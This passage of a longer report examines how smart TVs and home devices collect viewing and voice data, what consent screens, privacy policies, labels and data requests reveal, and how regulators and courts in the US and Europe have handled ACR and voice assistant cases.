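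People who also want to avoid streaming platforms can watch Blu-ray discs or use a computer for media, and an aerial will generally still work without the internet. These options take more effort, and they do not help with programmes that only a streaming service offers.

Other devices vary widely in how much they can do without the internet. A refrigerator should still keep food cold, but food recognition that relies on a server will stop. A robot vacuum cleaner can often still clean at the press of a button, although its owner may lose the map and schedule in the app. A smart speaker loses nearly all the functions people buy it for.

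## What privacy notices, labels and data requests reveal

Traffic tests cannot follow data beyond the first server it reaches. To learn who else receives it and how long anyone keeps it, owners have to rely on consent screens, privacy policies, labels and companies' replies to data requests. An audit would also establish what a device collects, when, and whether everyone who handles the data obeys the owner's settings. Most disclosures answer only one or two of these questions. They cannot show whether settings are obeyed, because an audit has to check a company's promise rather than rely on it.

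### Consent screens at setup

When Côté set up the Roku Pro Series television, he accepted Roku's Terms of Use in a web browser and found no specific mention of ACR in them. ACR came up only in the privacy policy linked from the voice remote's "Voice consent" setup screen.

He does not describe a separate question about ACR. If the feature is off by default in the US, as Roku says, owners there have nothing to refuse during setup. Owners who find it on can turn it off under Settings > Privacy > Smart TV Experience, which takes only a few presses if they know the menu's name. During setup, buyers would learn that Roku may collect data about what is on the screen only if they followed the link and read the policy, which they could skip by selecting "I understand."

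On Amazon's Fire TV sets, people accept the Conditions of Use, which cover ACR, just by continuing through setup. O'Keeffe points out that the prompts for the ACR picture modes on a Hisense and a TCL set did not clearly explain whether the company would keep the viewing data or combine it with other information.

The most detailed claims about how hard it is to refuse data collection come from lawsuits that Texas filed against five television makers in December 2025. ComplianceHub.wiki's *Texas Sues Five Major TV Manufacturers Over Smart TV Surveillance Without Consent* describes the alleged Samsung screen, "Smart Hub Terms & Conditions", with four notices and one prominent button, "I Agree to all". According to the complaint, as quoted in the news report *Texas sues biggest TV makers*, opting out later took about 15 clicks or more across at least four menus. The owner had to turn off Viewing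 Information Services and Interest-Based Ads in separate places.

Other brands allegedly require more clicks. iClarified (2026) reports that fully disabling tracking on an LG set takes more than 40. A Hisense owner allegedly needed more than 20 just to find the text explaining that "Enhanced Viewing Service" was ACR.

These are one side's counts, and they depend on what counts as a click. If every step down a list is a click, fifteen clicks may take less than half a minute. The difference between pressing one button and searching through four menus matters more than the exact number, because someone who wants to watch a film will probably press the button. Samsung did not agree that its service had broken any rules, according to Android Authority, but it settled with Texas in February 2026 and promised clearer disclosures, so its current screens may differ.

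Makers have grouped consents in this way since the early days of connected devices, according to a commentator in *Automated content recognition technology takes privacy enforcement spotlight*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Makers may also combine the ACR choice with features the television needs to work, so a person can agree to everything without deciding anything about ACR.

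### The Verge's 17 questions

The Verge published the seven makers' answers to its 17 yes-or-no questions on November 11, 2026. Asking every company the same thing makes their positions much easier to compare than their policies are. *Automatic content recognition on smart TVs and manufacturers' answers to 17 questions* gives these answers about ACR:

| Company | Answer |
|---|---|
| Amazon | ACR is off by default |
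| Apple | The Apple TV 4K does not use ACR |
| Google | The Google TV system does not itself use ACR to capture video from the screen, but television makers may add their own |
| LG | ACR is off by default, and uses sound but no images |
| Roku | Its equivalent feature is off by default in the US |
| Samsung | ACR is off by default, and the sets do not capture or store screenshots or recordings |
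| TCL | The operating system's provider or another company supplies ACR, and users choose it at setup |

Hisense did not respond after five attempts to contact it. Panasonic, Sony and Walmart's Vizio answered none of the questions. Not answering is not evidence of worse behaviour, and some of these companies disclose information elsewhere. For example, Sony says on its support page that its televisions do not capture and send images from the screen, according to Folgner (2026) in *Your smart TV can track what you watch*.

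A feature that stays off until someone presses "I Agree to all" is technically off by default, even if nearly everyone presses the button. This is probably how Samsung and LG can answer that ACR is off by default, although the 2024 audit of their TVs described opting in as the default choice during setup. Asking what share of owners have ACR on would have revealed more, but nobody can answer that question with yes or no.

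LG gave a more informative answer about sound, saying that its system makes audio fingerprints from the television's internal soundboard. This may explain why documents cited by the 2024 audit give LG's sampling interval as 10 milliseconds, which is implausibly short for video, although engineers commonly analyse sound in steps of about that length. If LG's sets use only sound, a silent spreadsheet on a connected laptop would give the company nothing to identify, but a film or a game still would. Outsiders can't confirm this from the traffic, which is encrypted, but the claim is specific enough for someone with access to the firmware to check.

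### Screenshots, snippets and signatures

Samsung has described the same technology in several ways. Its *Privacy Policy* for Hong Kong mentions "video snippets", and its policy for Taiwan, which took effect in February 2024, contains the same sentence. Its US support page refers to "unique signatures". Folgner quotes a third version from a guide that Samsung's advertising business wrote for advertisers.

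| Audience | Samsung's description |
|---|---|
| Advertisers, 2022 | Sets that have opted in take "glass-level screenshots every 500 milliseconds" and convert them into patterns |
| Owners in Hong Kong, from August 2022 | The set "transfers video snippets or TV tuner information" |
| Owners in the US, undated | ACR generates "unique signatures", and Samsung "does not record or watch" the content |
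| The Verge, November 2026 | The sets do not capture or store "screenshots, screen recordings, or video recordings" |

In an undated US supplement, Samsung also wrote that it provided "video or audio snippets" to other companies for an interactive feature called SyncPlus.

All four descriptions could refer to one process, in which the set holds a frame in memory for a moment, computes a fingerprint from it, discards the frame and sends the fingerprint. The traffic in the 2024 audit fits this, since the British Samsung set exchanged far too little data to have sent a piece of video for each sample. But the descriptions agree only if "snippet" means a fingerprint and "capture" means saving a copy, and neither is the word's ordinary meaning. Samsung told advertisers that its sets take screenshots, so its denial to The Verge is misleading unless the technology has changed since 2022.

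Samsung's practice may have changed, and the company may have left an old sentence in its regional policies. Sets in Hong Kong and Taiwan could also work differently from the British and American ones that researchers tested. Either statement alone would probably mislead a reader, because the Hong Kong policy implies that pieces of video leave the home and the answer to The Verge implies that nothing in the television analyzes the picture. A recording of the television's network traffic is better evidence than either statement.

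### What a privacy policy covers

Samsung's Hong Kong privacy policy, with its television supplement, is about 7,000 words long and takes about half an hour to read. It is quite specific about the kinds of data covered. For example, viewing history includes the channels, programmes and websites someone has viewed on the set and the time they spent on them. The section on this data doesn't specify how often the set samples it, although Samsung gave advertisers a figure in the same year.

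Samsung is much less specific about who receives the data and how long it keeps it. It lists recipients by category, such as affiliates, business partners and service providers. It promises to keep personal information only as long as necessary for the purpose it was collected for, or longer if a law or contract requires it. It gives no specific period, so an owner cannot tell whether Samsung keeps a viewing record for a week or for ten years.

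Under the policy, if an owner disables a feature, Samsung stops collecting viewing history "for that particular feature or service". Interest-based advertising is a separate service that may also use ACR, so turning off Viewing Information Services alone might leave ACR running for advertisements. This fits the Texas claim that owners must turn off two settings.

American buyers may find it hard to read the equivalent terms before they pay. Samsung's US support page refers them to two notices in the television's Settings menu for details.

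Vizio's policy discloses more about how data is used after it is collected. Folgner quotes it as saying that Vizio licenses viewing data to advertisers, analytics companies, media companies and others. The data may also be combined with smartphone locations, web history and purchases. The policy gives buyers a realistic idea of what the data is for, but it lists types of companies without naming them.

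Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed the privacy protections that makers publicly document for 86 smart home devices from 46 manufacturers. They found the devices through web searches in September 2025, then looked for protections on official websites and in white papers. Two researchers classified the results, along with the protections proposed in 117 academic papers.

The makers mostly documented the same few measures: options to delete data, physical controls such as mute buttons, software settings, and processing on the device. Deletion options were especially prominent. Zhang and colleagues call this approach reactive, because it helps owners manage data that a company already has but does little to prevent collection. The makers did not document the more inventive measures that academics had proposed, including ways to control what each member of a household can see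 or do. But the academics had often ignored cost and compatibility and had rarely tested their ideas in real homes, so makers may have had good reasons not to adopt them.

The review covers only what makers' documents say, so the researchers did not check whether a documented delete button deletes anything. They left out any protection that a maker did not mention, arguing that a buyer would reasonably treat it as absent. They cite a large earlier analysis by Manandhar and others, which found that makers' privacy policies were imprecise, difficult to assess and incomplete in the devices they covered.

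### Privacy and security labels

A label condenses this kind of information so that people can read it in a shop. Security labels cover how well a product resists attack, while privacy labels summarise what data it collects and why, so a product can do very well on one and badly on the other.

The US Cyber Trust Mark is a voluntary security label for connected devices. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) adopted rules for it in March 2024, and the White House announced its launch in January 2025. An accredited laboratory tests a device against government criteria, and a product that passes can carry a shield logo with a QR code. The code links to details such as how to change the password and how long the maker will supply security updates.

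In 2025 the FCC began investigating UL Solutions, the testing company it had chosen as the scheme's lead administrator, over its ties to China. UL Solutions withdrew that December, so the scheme began 2026 with no lead administrator and no labelled products in the shops.

Even a working Cyber Trust Mark would leave most of the audit questions unanswered. A television could encrypt all its traffic, install every update promptly and still send a fingerprint of the owner's laptop screen once a minute. The mark would have helped with the security flaw in Vidaa televisions that exposed other households' viewing, if the laboratory had found the flaw. Buyers would not learn from the mark who receives their data or how long the recipients keep it.

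Privacy labels, which Apple requires for apps, are more relevant. Developers fill in a standard form stating what data an app collects, why, and whether they use it to track people. In *AVP-Inspect*, Xiong, Simhadri and colleagues (2026) tested such declarations on the Apple Vision Pro headset. They built a device that imitates a Bluetooth mouse, used it to operate 324 apps for 20 minutes each, and compared each app's traffic with its label, its privacy policy and its machine-readable declaration to Apple.

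The researchers found at least one mismatch in 188 apps, or 58%. This figure counts a mismatch with any of the three documents, so it is not the error rate of the labels alone. More than 60% of the data flows lacked proper disclosure. In a check on 50 apps, the automated test caught 151 of the 157 mismatches that people had found by hand.

Most of the omissions involved other companies' software built into the apps. A developer who does not know what this software sends can fill in a label incorrectly without meaning to. Television makers have the same problem when another company supplies the operating system or the ACR, as TCL's answer to The Verge suggests. Unless someone tests the product, the label's accuracy depends on how much the maker knows about what the product sends.

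### Asking for one's own data

People learn more from seeing their data than from reading a description of it. This is easiest for owners of Amazon and Google speakers, who can open a page that lists their past requests. These pages show what the speaker recorded and when, and the laboratory tests from 2020 found them fairly accurate. They also give some evidence about retention, because if a recording from three years ago still plays, the company has kept it. Deleting a recording from the page doesn't prove that all data about the request is gone, since Amazon may keep other records of it. The pages also don't list everyone who received the data.

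For anything else, the owner can send a formal request. Three laws give an idea of what companies must provide:

| Law | Data covered | What the owner learns about recipients | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), since May 2018 | All personal data about the person | Names, with limited exceptions | One month, or three for complex requests |
| California Consumer Privacy Act, since January 2020 | Personal information about the person or household | Categories | 45 days, or 90 with notice |
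| EU Data Act, since September 2025 | Data from the use of a connected product | Whether the service provider intends to let others use the data, stated before the contract | Without undue delay |

The GDPR requires the fullest answer to a data request. A company must state why it uses the data and how long it expects to keep the data, or how it decides that period. In January 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a company must name the actual recipients of a person's data if that person asks, unless it cannot identify them or the request is clearly unfounded or excessive. Other US states have laws similar to California's, and a few go further on naming recipients. Oregon and Minnesota let people ask for a list of specific third parties, though the list may cover everyone's data rather than only the requester's.

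These rights work less well for a television that nobody has logged in to. The company may store the viewing history under an advertising identifier and reply that it cannot tell whose it is. The GDPR allows that reply if it is true, although the person can provide more information to identify themselves. An owner could copy the identifier from the television's menu, but this proves only that they have access to the set. If four people share the set, a full reply to one of them would reveal what the other three watched.

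#### The EU Data Act

The EU's Data Act covers the data a connected product generates, whether or not the data identify anyone. Since September 12, 2025, people who own, rent or lease such a product in the EU have been able to request any of these data that the company can readily obtain. They pay nothing and can have the data sent to another company, such as an independent repairer. Products that go on the market after September 12, 2026 must also give users direct access to the data where relevant and technically feasible.

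Before the sale, sellers must also state what type of data the product can generate and roughly how much, whether it stores the data on the device or on a remote server, and for how long. A buyer comparing two washing machines in the shop could therefore learn something about how long each one's data is kept, which almost no other disclosure makes possible.

The act is most useful for appliances. It clearly covers a washing machine's record of programmes and faults, and much of what a robot vacuum cleaner measures. Its coverage of televisions is less certain because its recitals, which courts use to interpret it, exclude data that a product generates when someone records, transmits, displays or plays content. A company could argue that this exclusion applies to viewing records, so an owner might receive the television's fault log but not its ACR history. The act covers requests to a voice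 assistant only where they concern a connected product. Asking a speaker to start the dishwasher would qualify, but asking it for a joke probably would not.

The act also excludes information that a company has inferred or derived through further investment. Small companies are largely exempt from the sharing duties, and others can refuse in exceptional cases to protect trade secrets.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amendments in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The amendments would give makers more room to withhold trade secrets that might reach countries with weaker protection. The package would also let companies refuse or charge for GDPR requests from people who abuse the right for purposes other than protecting their data. Researchers who request data to test a company might have to argue that they are not abusing the right. The European Parliament and the member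 states' governments must agree to the changes.

#### Checking the replies

A company's reply to a data request is useful to an auditor only if someone can compare it with what the device or the company did. Researchers have rarely done this for household devices. In the best example, the 2022 study of Alexa, Amazon's replies listed interests for only three of the nine accounts, but advertisers' bids differed significantly from the control's for six. So at least three accounts attracted different bids even though Amazon had listed no interests for them.

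An owner who relied on Amazon's reply alone would have concluded that their requests had not affected their advertisements. Amazon did not necessarily withhold anything, because the bids may have depended on something other than a stored list of interests.

A tester could try something similar with a television by playing twenty obscure films from a laptop connected by HDMI, recording the traffic, and then requesting the household's viewing data. If the reply listed the films and the times, it would show that the company had identified the films and kept a record of them. An empty reply would be harder to interpret, because the company might have failed to recognise the films, deleted the records, or been unable to link them to the person who asked. The test would be more useful after an opt-out, when a list of the films would show that recognition had continued. Measurements of encrypted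 traffic alone, such as those in *Watching the Watchers*, could not show either of these things.

### What a truthful reply can leave out

A company can describe a feature accurately and still omit important information. Vizio once told buyers that its Smart Interactivity setting "enables program offers and suggestions", according to Folgner. Few buyers would have guessed that Vizio was recording what they watched second by second and selling the data.

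Replies to data requests can easily omit inferences because a company may never store them. Suppose a company holds a list of 600 programmes that a household has watched. Each time an advertising slot comes up for sale, its software uses the list to estimate whether someone in the household is about to buy a car, then discards the estimate. The company's reply to a request would be complete if it listed the 600 programmes and didn't mention cars. If the company did store the estimate, the GDPR would generally cover it. California's attorney general reached a similar conclusion about stored inferences in 2022, but said that companies need not reveal trade secrets such as the method behind them.

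A platform can also sell targeted advertising without handing over the underlying data. For example, it can show an advertiser's ads to households that watch rugby while keeping the list of households to itself. It can then truthfully say that it does not sell viewing histories, even though it has earned money from them and the advertiser has used them to choose its audience.

When a maker sells a household's data, it may know only the first buyer. Suppose a television maker answers a data request by naming eight companies that received the household's viewing data, and each of those passed it to five more. The answer would be accurate but cover only eight of the 48 recipients. To find the other 40, the owner would have to send a request to each of the eight, and each could take a month or more to reply.

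## What regulators and courts can find out and enforce

When a television maker sells a household's viewing data, a regulator can demand records from the buyer and then from the companies that buyer supplied, all of which are legally required to answer. Regulators and courts can therefore trace transfers that don't appear in recordings of the television's network traffic. How much the public has learned this way depends on which cases were brought and how they ended.

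### Powers that testers lack

In the US, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and state attorneys general can investigate a company before they sue it. They can send it a civil investigative demand, which works much like a subpoena and may require the company to hand over documents, answer written questions and send employees to testify under oath. Private claimants get similar access through discovery, the exchange of evidence before a trial, but usually only after a judge finds that their complaint states a valid claim. In Europe, data protection authorities can order a company to provide information, enter its premises and examine its equipment.

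Suppose a tester turns off ACR and plays an obscure film from a laptop, and the television keeps sending encrypted data to a suspected ACR server. The tester cannot read the data, but a regulator could demand every record the company holds under the set's advertising identifier. If the film's title appeared there with the right date and time, the regulator would not have to guess what the traffic contained. An engineer's email admitting that the opt-out fails on older models would be just as useful.

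Courts can also order a company to delete data or pay for regular outside assessments. Together, these powers let regulators and courts establish everything an audit must, including how long a company keeps data and whether its servers apply the owner's settings.

Most cases end in a settlement, and much of the evidence stays confidential. The public sees the complaint, which is one side's account, and the settlement terms. A settlement doesn't establish whether the complaint was true, and companies usually deny it or admit nothing.

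### What a case has to prove

US consumer law prohibits deceptive and unfair practices. A practice is deceptive if a statement or omission is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decisions, so an accurate description can be deceptive because of what it leaves out. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that people cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. A maker can therefore use the argument about cheaper televisions to defend against a charge of unfairness, but it helps little against a charge of deception.

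Under EU law, a company needs a legal basis to process any personal data, and consent is one of six. Consent counts only if it is freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and it must be as easy to withdraw as to give. A separate rule generally requires consent before a company reads information from someone's device, unless this is strictly necessary to provide a service the person asked for. The European Data Protection Board, which represents the national authorities, said in its 2021 guidelines on voice assistants that carrying out a user's request doesn't require this consent but profiling the user does.

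Wiretap laws prohibit intercepting the contents of a communication without consent. US federal law generally requires consent from only one participant, but California requires it from everyone in a confidential conversation. These laws are hard to apply to televisions, because a court has to decide whether a fingerprint of what is on screen counts as "contents", and whether a film playing on someone's own set is a communication that anyone intercepted. They apply more clearly when a smart speaker activates by mistake and picks up a conversation between two people who weren't addressing it.

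Visitors who have never seen a television's terms have not agreed to them, even if the owner has. According to InternetUA's *LG звинуватили у прослуховуванні власників телевізорів* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a BGR article, LG's revised terms make owners responsible for complying with wiretap law when voice recognition may record people nearby. LG replied that its televisions do not collect, record or store conversations in the room, and that any features that can do so are optional.

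The US Congress passed the Video Privacy Protection Act in 1988, after a newspaper published a Supreme Court nominee's video rental history. The act prohibits companies that supply videos from knowingly disclosing what an identifiable person watched, and provides for damages of $2,500. In 2017, a federal appeals court rejected a claim that ESPN's Roku app had broken this law by sending an analytics company the device's serial number and the names of videos. The court ruled that this did not identify the viewer, because an ordinary person could not use a serial number to do so. In the 2020 study of streaming apps, 128 Roku apps sent the device's serial number to third parties.

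A private claimant in a federal court must also show a concrete injury. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit bureau had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. The Supreme Court held that the 1,853 people whose reports had gone to other businesses could claim damages for the error, but the other 6,332 could not because it had stayed in the bureau's files. Someone whose viewing history never left the maker's servers might face the same objection, although some courts treat secret tracking as an injury in itself. Government agencies do not have to show that a particular owner was injured in this way, which is one reason they can bring cases that owners cannot.

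### Vizio's sale of viewing data

The first private suit against Vizio came more than a year before the government's. *Popular TV Maker Spies on Customers, Lawsuit Claims* (Roberts, 2015) reported that a Californian, Palma Reed, was seeking at least $5 million on behalf of owners whose viewing data Vizio had allegedly shared with advertisers and data brokers.

The FTC and New Jersey's attorney general filed their case against Vizio in February 2017, together with a settlement. They alleged that the company had collected viewing data from 11 million televisions with automatic content recognition (ACR) on by default. InternetUA's *Смарт-телевізори стежать за тим, що ви дивитеся* (2026) notes that Vizio had also added ACR to older models through remote updates, so some owners got it on sets they had bought without it.

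According to the complaint, Vizio sold the data to companies for measuring audiences, for checking whether advertisements had worked, and later for targeting advertisements on people's other devices. In March 2016, while the investigation was under way, Vizio sent a notice about the collection to its televisions. The notice disappeared after 30 seconds if nobody responded, according to the complaint.

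Vizio paid $2.2 million, or 20 cents for each television, and neither admitted nor denied the allegations. The order required it to:

- explain its collection and sharing of viewing data prominently, outside the privacy policy, and obtain express consent
- delete the viewing data it had collected before March 1, 2016
- run a privacy programme and have an outside assessor examine it every two years for twenty years

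Maureen Ohlhausen, then the FTC's acting chair, supported the case but questioned whether collecting viewing data without consent caused the "substantial injury" that the unfairness test requires. The case settled without resolving that question, so it is weaker authority on harm than on deception.

Owners settled their private claims separately for $17 million, in a settlement covering about 16 million televisions. That is roughly a dollar per television before legal fees, but several times what the government obtained.

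Outside assessments are limited because the company chooses and pays the assessor, who may rely heavily on what managers say. Facebook's assessor found the company's privacy controls effective for a period in which Facebook discovered that Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on millions of its users. But someone assessing a television maker can at least ask to see its servers, which Côté and the Northeastern researchers could not do.

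### Children's recordings on Alexa

In May 2023, the FTC and the US Justice Department accused Amazon of breaking a federal law that lets companies keep a child's data only as long as they reasonably need it. According to their complaint, more than 800,000 children had their own Alexa profiles, and Amazon kept their voice recordings indefinitely by default.

The complaint also alleged that, despite its promises, Amazon sometimes kept a recording's transcript in another database after a parent deleted the recording, and kept location data that users had asked it to delete. Owners could not have discovered this by checking the activity page, where the deleted recording would no longer appear.

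Amazon paid a $25 million civil penalty, about $31 for each of those profiles, and denied breaking the law. The order required it to delete inactive child profiles, stop building or improving products with data that people had asked it to delete, and tell users about the case. The allegations about deletion remain unproven, but they are considerably better evidence than a suspicion based on network traffic because they came from an investigation with access to company records.

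### The Siri and Google Assistant settlements

The two largest private settlements over voice assistants both followed 2019 news reports that contractors were listening to recordings. The claimants argued that the assistants had activated by mistake and recorded private conversations without consent. The table gives the main terms.

| | Siri | Google Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | January 2025 | January 2026 |
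| Amount | $95 million | $68 million |
| Period covered | From September 2014 | From May 2016 |
| Company's position | Apple denied wrongdoing | Google denied wrongdoing |

The Siri settlement covered phones and computers as well as the HomePod speaker and Apple TV. People could claim up to $20 per device for at most five devices. Apple's total payment equals about nine hours of its profit in its 2024 financial year. Apple also had to confirm that it had deleted individual Siri recordings from before October 2019, and to explain publicly how people can choose to share recordings with it.

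Some claimants also said that they saw advertisements related to their private conversations. In the Siri case, two people described seeing advertisements for Air Jordan shoes and Olive Garden restaurants after mentioning them aloud. Apple said that it had never used Siri data to build marketing profiles. Neither settlement decided whether private conversations had been used for advertising, so neither proves that assistants listen in order to sell advertisements. The evidence for misactivations does not depend on the lawsuits, because laboratories have measured them.

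### The Texas lawsuits

On December 15, 2025, Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton sued Sony, Samsung, LG, Hisense and TCL separately in state courts. According to SamMobile (2025), the central allegation is that the companies' TVs take screenshots every 500 milliseconds and send them to the maker's servers or partners without consent. Texas also argued that personalised recommendations and targeted advertising were not legitimate purposes for collecting such data. It sought up to $10,000 for each violation of the Texas Deceptive Trade Practices Act, with higher penalties for violations affecting older people.

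The complaints have much in common. The IAPP reports that they cover what people watch through cable boxes and other HDMI devices, and traffic tests support this part of the case best. The 2024 audit is evidence against the claim that the sets send a screenshot every half second, at least for Samsung. In the complaint against Samsung, as quoted in *Texas sues biggest TV makers*, Texas also calls customers' consent "meaningless" because the explanations are hidden and vague. Texas did not need secret documents to argue this, because anyone can look at the screens where the explanations appear.

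According to ChannelNews' *Attorney General Claims LG TVs Are Mass Surveillance Devices*, the suit against LG alleges that the company's webOS software tracked, analysed and sold details of what people watched on streaming services, broadcasts and external devices. For Hisense and TCL, Paxton also raised a concern about their ties to China. An allegation that a Chinese company might have to give data to its government is a claim about risk, not evidence that it did so.

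#### Emergency orders

Willkie (2025), a law firm's bulletin, reports that within days of Texas suing Hisense, a court temporarily barred the company from collecting ACR data about Texans or passing it on. Such an order is meant to prevent harm while a case gets started and is not a ruling on who is right. In Texas, it normally lasts no more than 14 days unless the court extends it.

A judge issued a similar order against Samsung on January 5, 2026, citing likely violations of Texas law, but withdrew it a day later, according to CyberInsider's *Samsung to update smart TV data practices following Texas lawsuit* (2026). He had learned that the request was already due for a hearing. Bloomberg Law's *Samsung Defeats Texas’ Bid to Halt TV Tech Following Court Error* (2026) reports that he refused the order after that hearing, on January 9.

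In between, Paxton's office said in a press release, *Attorney General Ken Paxton Secures Major Win by Stopping Samsung* (2026), that Samsung "was found to have been collecting" personal data through ACR and had flagrantly broken Texas law. No court had made a finding after weighing both sides' evidence.

#### The agreements with Samsung and LG

Samsung settled Texas's lawsuit on February 26, 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Samsung Updates Privacy Notice to End Paxton TV Spying Lawsuit* (2026) reports that the company will stop collecting ACR data without informed consent and will add clear and conspicuous consent screens. The agreement does not ban ACR. Samsung maintained that it had never broken state law, according to FOX 26 Houston's *Samsung updates TV data consent settings after Texas sues over 'spying'*.

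LG followed on May 11 with an agreed judgment, a set of terms that both sides ask a court to adopt. Bloomberg Law's *LG Changes Data Collection Consent to End Texas TV Spy Suit* (2026) says that LG must obtain consent when it explains ACR or immediately afterwards. This should prevent LG from asking for consent several menus later, when the owner has forgotten the explanation.

Texas's smart TV privacy settlement with LG includes a pop-up notice on the television, the same notice on LG's website, a simple opt-out and a ban on transferring viewing data to the Chinese Communist Party, according to National Law Review's *Texas Obtains Smart TV Privacy Settlement With LG* (2026). LG denies liability, according to *Texas Secures LG Smart TV Privacy Deal With Pop-Up Consent* on the news aggregator Particle.news.

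An opt-out alone, unlike prior consent, can leave collection on until someone objects. Digital Policy Alert's *Texas Attorney General reached settlement with LG Electronics* reports that the judgment requires "affirmative express consent", so collection should begin only after the owner agrees. The opt-out then lets owners change their minds.

The table gives the status of each case. The last three were ongoing on June 30, 2026, according to *4 Times Smart TVs Were Accused Of Collecting User Data Without Consent* (Hood, 2026).

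| Maker | Emergency order | Lawsuit |
|---|---|---|
| Samsung | Issued January 5, withdrawn a day later, refused January 9 | Settled February 26, 2026, with Samsung denying any violation |
| LG | None reported | Agreed judgment of May 11, 2026 |
| Hisense | Issued December 2025 | Continuing |
| Sony | None reported | Continuing |
| TCL | None reported | Continuing |

#### Sets outside Texas, and who checks

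The Samsung and LG agreements both protect Texans. Digital Policy Alert's *Texas Attorney General reached agreement with Samsung Electronics America* describes the Samsung agreement as concerning viewing data from Texas consumers, and Bloomberg Law describes LG's duty to get consent as concerning the same data from its Texas customers. About one American in eleven lives in Texas, so if the 33 million US sets that LG Ad Solutions counted in 2025 are spread evenly across the population, about 3 million of them are there.

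The makers may well use the new screens everywhere, since one version of the software is cheaper to maintain than two. But they could limit the change to Texas, because a television's IP address or the postcode its owner entered usually shows which state the television is in. An owner in Ohio could not enforce the Texas terms, and one in Germany would have to rely on European law.

Reports of the two deals mention no outside assessor, no payment and no duty to delete data collected before the change. Texas can go back to court if it learns of a breach, but some breaches are hard to detect. Anyone with a new television can confirm in a few minutes that a pop-up appears, but it is much harder to confirm that the set stops collecting data after someone says no. The Northeastern tests later found traffic from a Samsung set continuing after an opt-out. A Texas investigator could ask Samsung for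 the records behind that traffic, and an assessor with regular access could look for such problems without waiting for a university to publish a study.

### Owners' own lawsuits

Private suits against television makers have multiplied. Swift (2025), in *US privacy claims against Samsung, Sony, Samba over smart TVs mount*, reported that Samba TV, which supplies automatic content recognition (ACR) software to many brands, was facing a class action in California. A case against a supplier could matter more than one against a single maker, because the same software runs on several brands' sets. In January 2026, five Samsung TV owners sued under state privacy laws and the federal video privacy law. InternetUA reported in July that their case was unresolved.

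The Sony case shows how hard such claims are to bring. According to Law360's *Sony Must Face Trimmed Suit Over Smart TV Data Collection*, a federal judge in California dismissed most of a proposed class action, including more than a dozen wiretap and privacy allegations. Two claims based on common law, which judges have developed over time, survived. The judge dismissed the others because the owners had not described the alleged violations adequately, and did not rule on Sony's conduct.

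To get Sony's internal records, owners must first describe in some detail what its televisions intercept and who receives it, but the best evidence of that is in the records. Traffic tests can help owners write a more specific complaint. The two surviving claims should still give them some access to Sony's documents.

### Portugal and the rest of Europe

In October 2026, the consumer association Citizens Voice sued LG in Lisbon's civil court over alleged data collection and recording of conversations in homes, as Notícias de Coimbra's *Tem uma televisão LG em casa?* (2026) reports. The suit followed the Gamers Nexus investigation of LG televisions, in which the recordings came from sets the researchers had taken control of. The association wants some models taken off sale and others updated, according to TechRadar's *Smart TVs study suggests opting out of data tracking doesn't always work*.

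Citizens Voice also asks the court to examine LG's public denial. GDiasPT (2026), in *LG responde a acusações sobre gravação de conversas nas Smart TVs*, had pointed out that LG did not answer all the accusations in its statement, although it said that no sensitive feature is on by default. TechRadar lists matters that LG did not directly explain, including named security flaws and tests of audio stored while a set was offline. A company can leave a newspaper's questions unanswered, but in court it may have to produce documents or face an expert with access to its software. So far the case consists of allegations, and LG denies the report behind them.

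Portuguese law lets associations sue on behalf of everyone affected who doesn't opt out, so one case could cover most LG owners in the country. The Portugal Post's *800,000 Vodafone Customers Winning Refunds* describes a recent Supreme Court ruling on silent billing, which Citizens Voice welcomed as a model for other countries. The ruling suggests that Portuguese courts can handle claims this large, although a refund is much easier to calculate than the value of a recorded conversation.

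Other European authorities have dealt with connected televisions for more than a decade. In 2013, the Dutch data protection authority found that the maker of Philips televisions had collected viewing data without properly informing people or obtaining valid consent. Hans (2016), in *Users must be informed by manufacturers about data transfer*, reports that a Frankfurt court required a manufacturer to tell buyers more about data collection and barred it from using unreasonably long terms or privacy policies. The disputed function was already on when the sets arrived. Both authorities decided whether the companies had broken the law, unlike in the American settlements.

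Authorities can also act before a full case. In August 2019, Hamburg's data protection authority began proceedings to bar Google's staff and contractors for three months from listening to Google Assistant recordings, and Google paused the reviews across the EU. This took weeks, whereas the settlement with the assistant's American users took more than six years.

Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, questioned television makers across the German market and reported in 2020 that nearly all of them had privacy policies with serious shortcomings. An inquiry like this covers the whole market, unlike individual lawsuits, but the authority had no power to enforce consumer protection law based on its findings. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office published draft guidance for makers of connected products in June 2025. Guidance sets out what the regulator expects of companies,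 but does not show what any particular television sends.

### Delay and coverage

Legal action usually comes years after a practice begins. Vizio had collected viewing data for three years before the FTC's order. LG introduced its first ACR system in 2013, and Texas sued twelve years later. By then, advertisers had used much of the data, and deleting the manufacturer's copy does not delete theirs.

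Enforcement is also uneven across companies and products. Texas sued five makers, but not Vizio, Roku or Amazon. Michigan and Florida each sued Roku in 2025, mainly over children's data. The American cases concern televisions and voice assistants, so nobody has used these powers in them to find out what a refrigerator's camera uploads or where a robot vacuum's maps go. The Vizio order does little for owners of those appliances unless other makers choose to follow it.

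Penalties may not deter makers much either. Twenty cents per television is small compared with what a platform can earn from a household, and makers can treat it as a business expense. Consent requirements probably affect makers more, because each owner who refuses leaves them less data to sell.

When the Northeastern researchers found that opting out made no difference to a Vizio set's traffic, the company said the traffic was diagnostic. Testers could not settle whether that was true, but an assessor working under the Vizio order could compare the explanation with the records on Vizio's servers. These outside assessments should continue into the 2030s. The FTC does not routinely publish full assessments, however, so owners might learn the answer only if the agency acted on it.

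## Device designs that would let owners check

Under the Vizio order, owners depend on an assessor they did not choose, who reports to an agency that rarely publishes the results. Makers could instead build devices and servers that let owners, or testers they trust, check some facts themselves. No single design lets them answer all five audit questions: what a device collects, when, who receives the data, how long the recipients keep it, and whether the owner's settings work.

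| Design | Audit questions it helps to answer | Household device on sale that uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Processing kept at home | Who receives the data, how long they keep it | Home Assistant Voice Preview Edition |
| Switch that cuts power to a sensor | When the device collects data, whether it obeys that one setting | Amazon Echo Dot |
| Old encryption keys for the owner | What the device sends and when, the first recipient, whether an opt-out stops the sending | None known |
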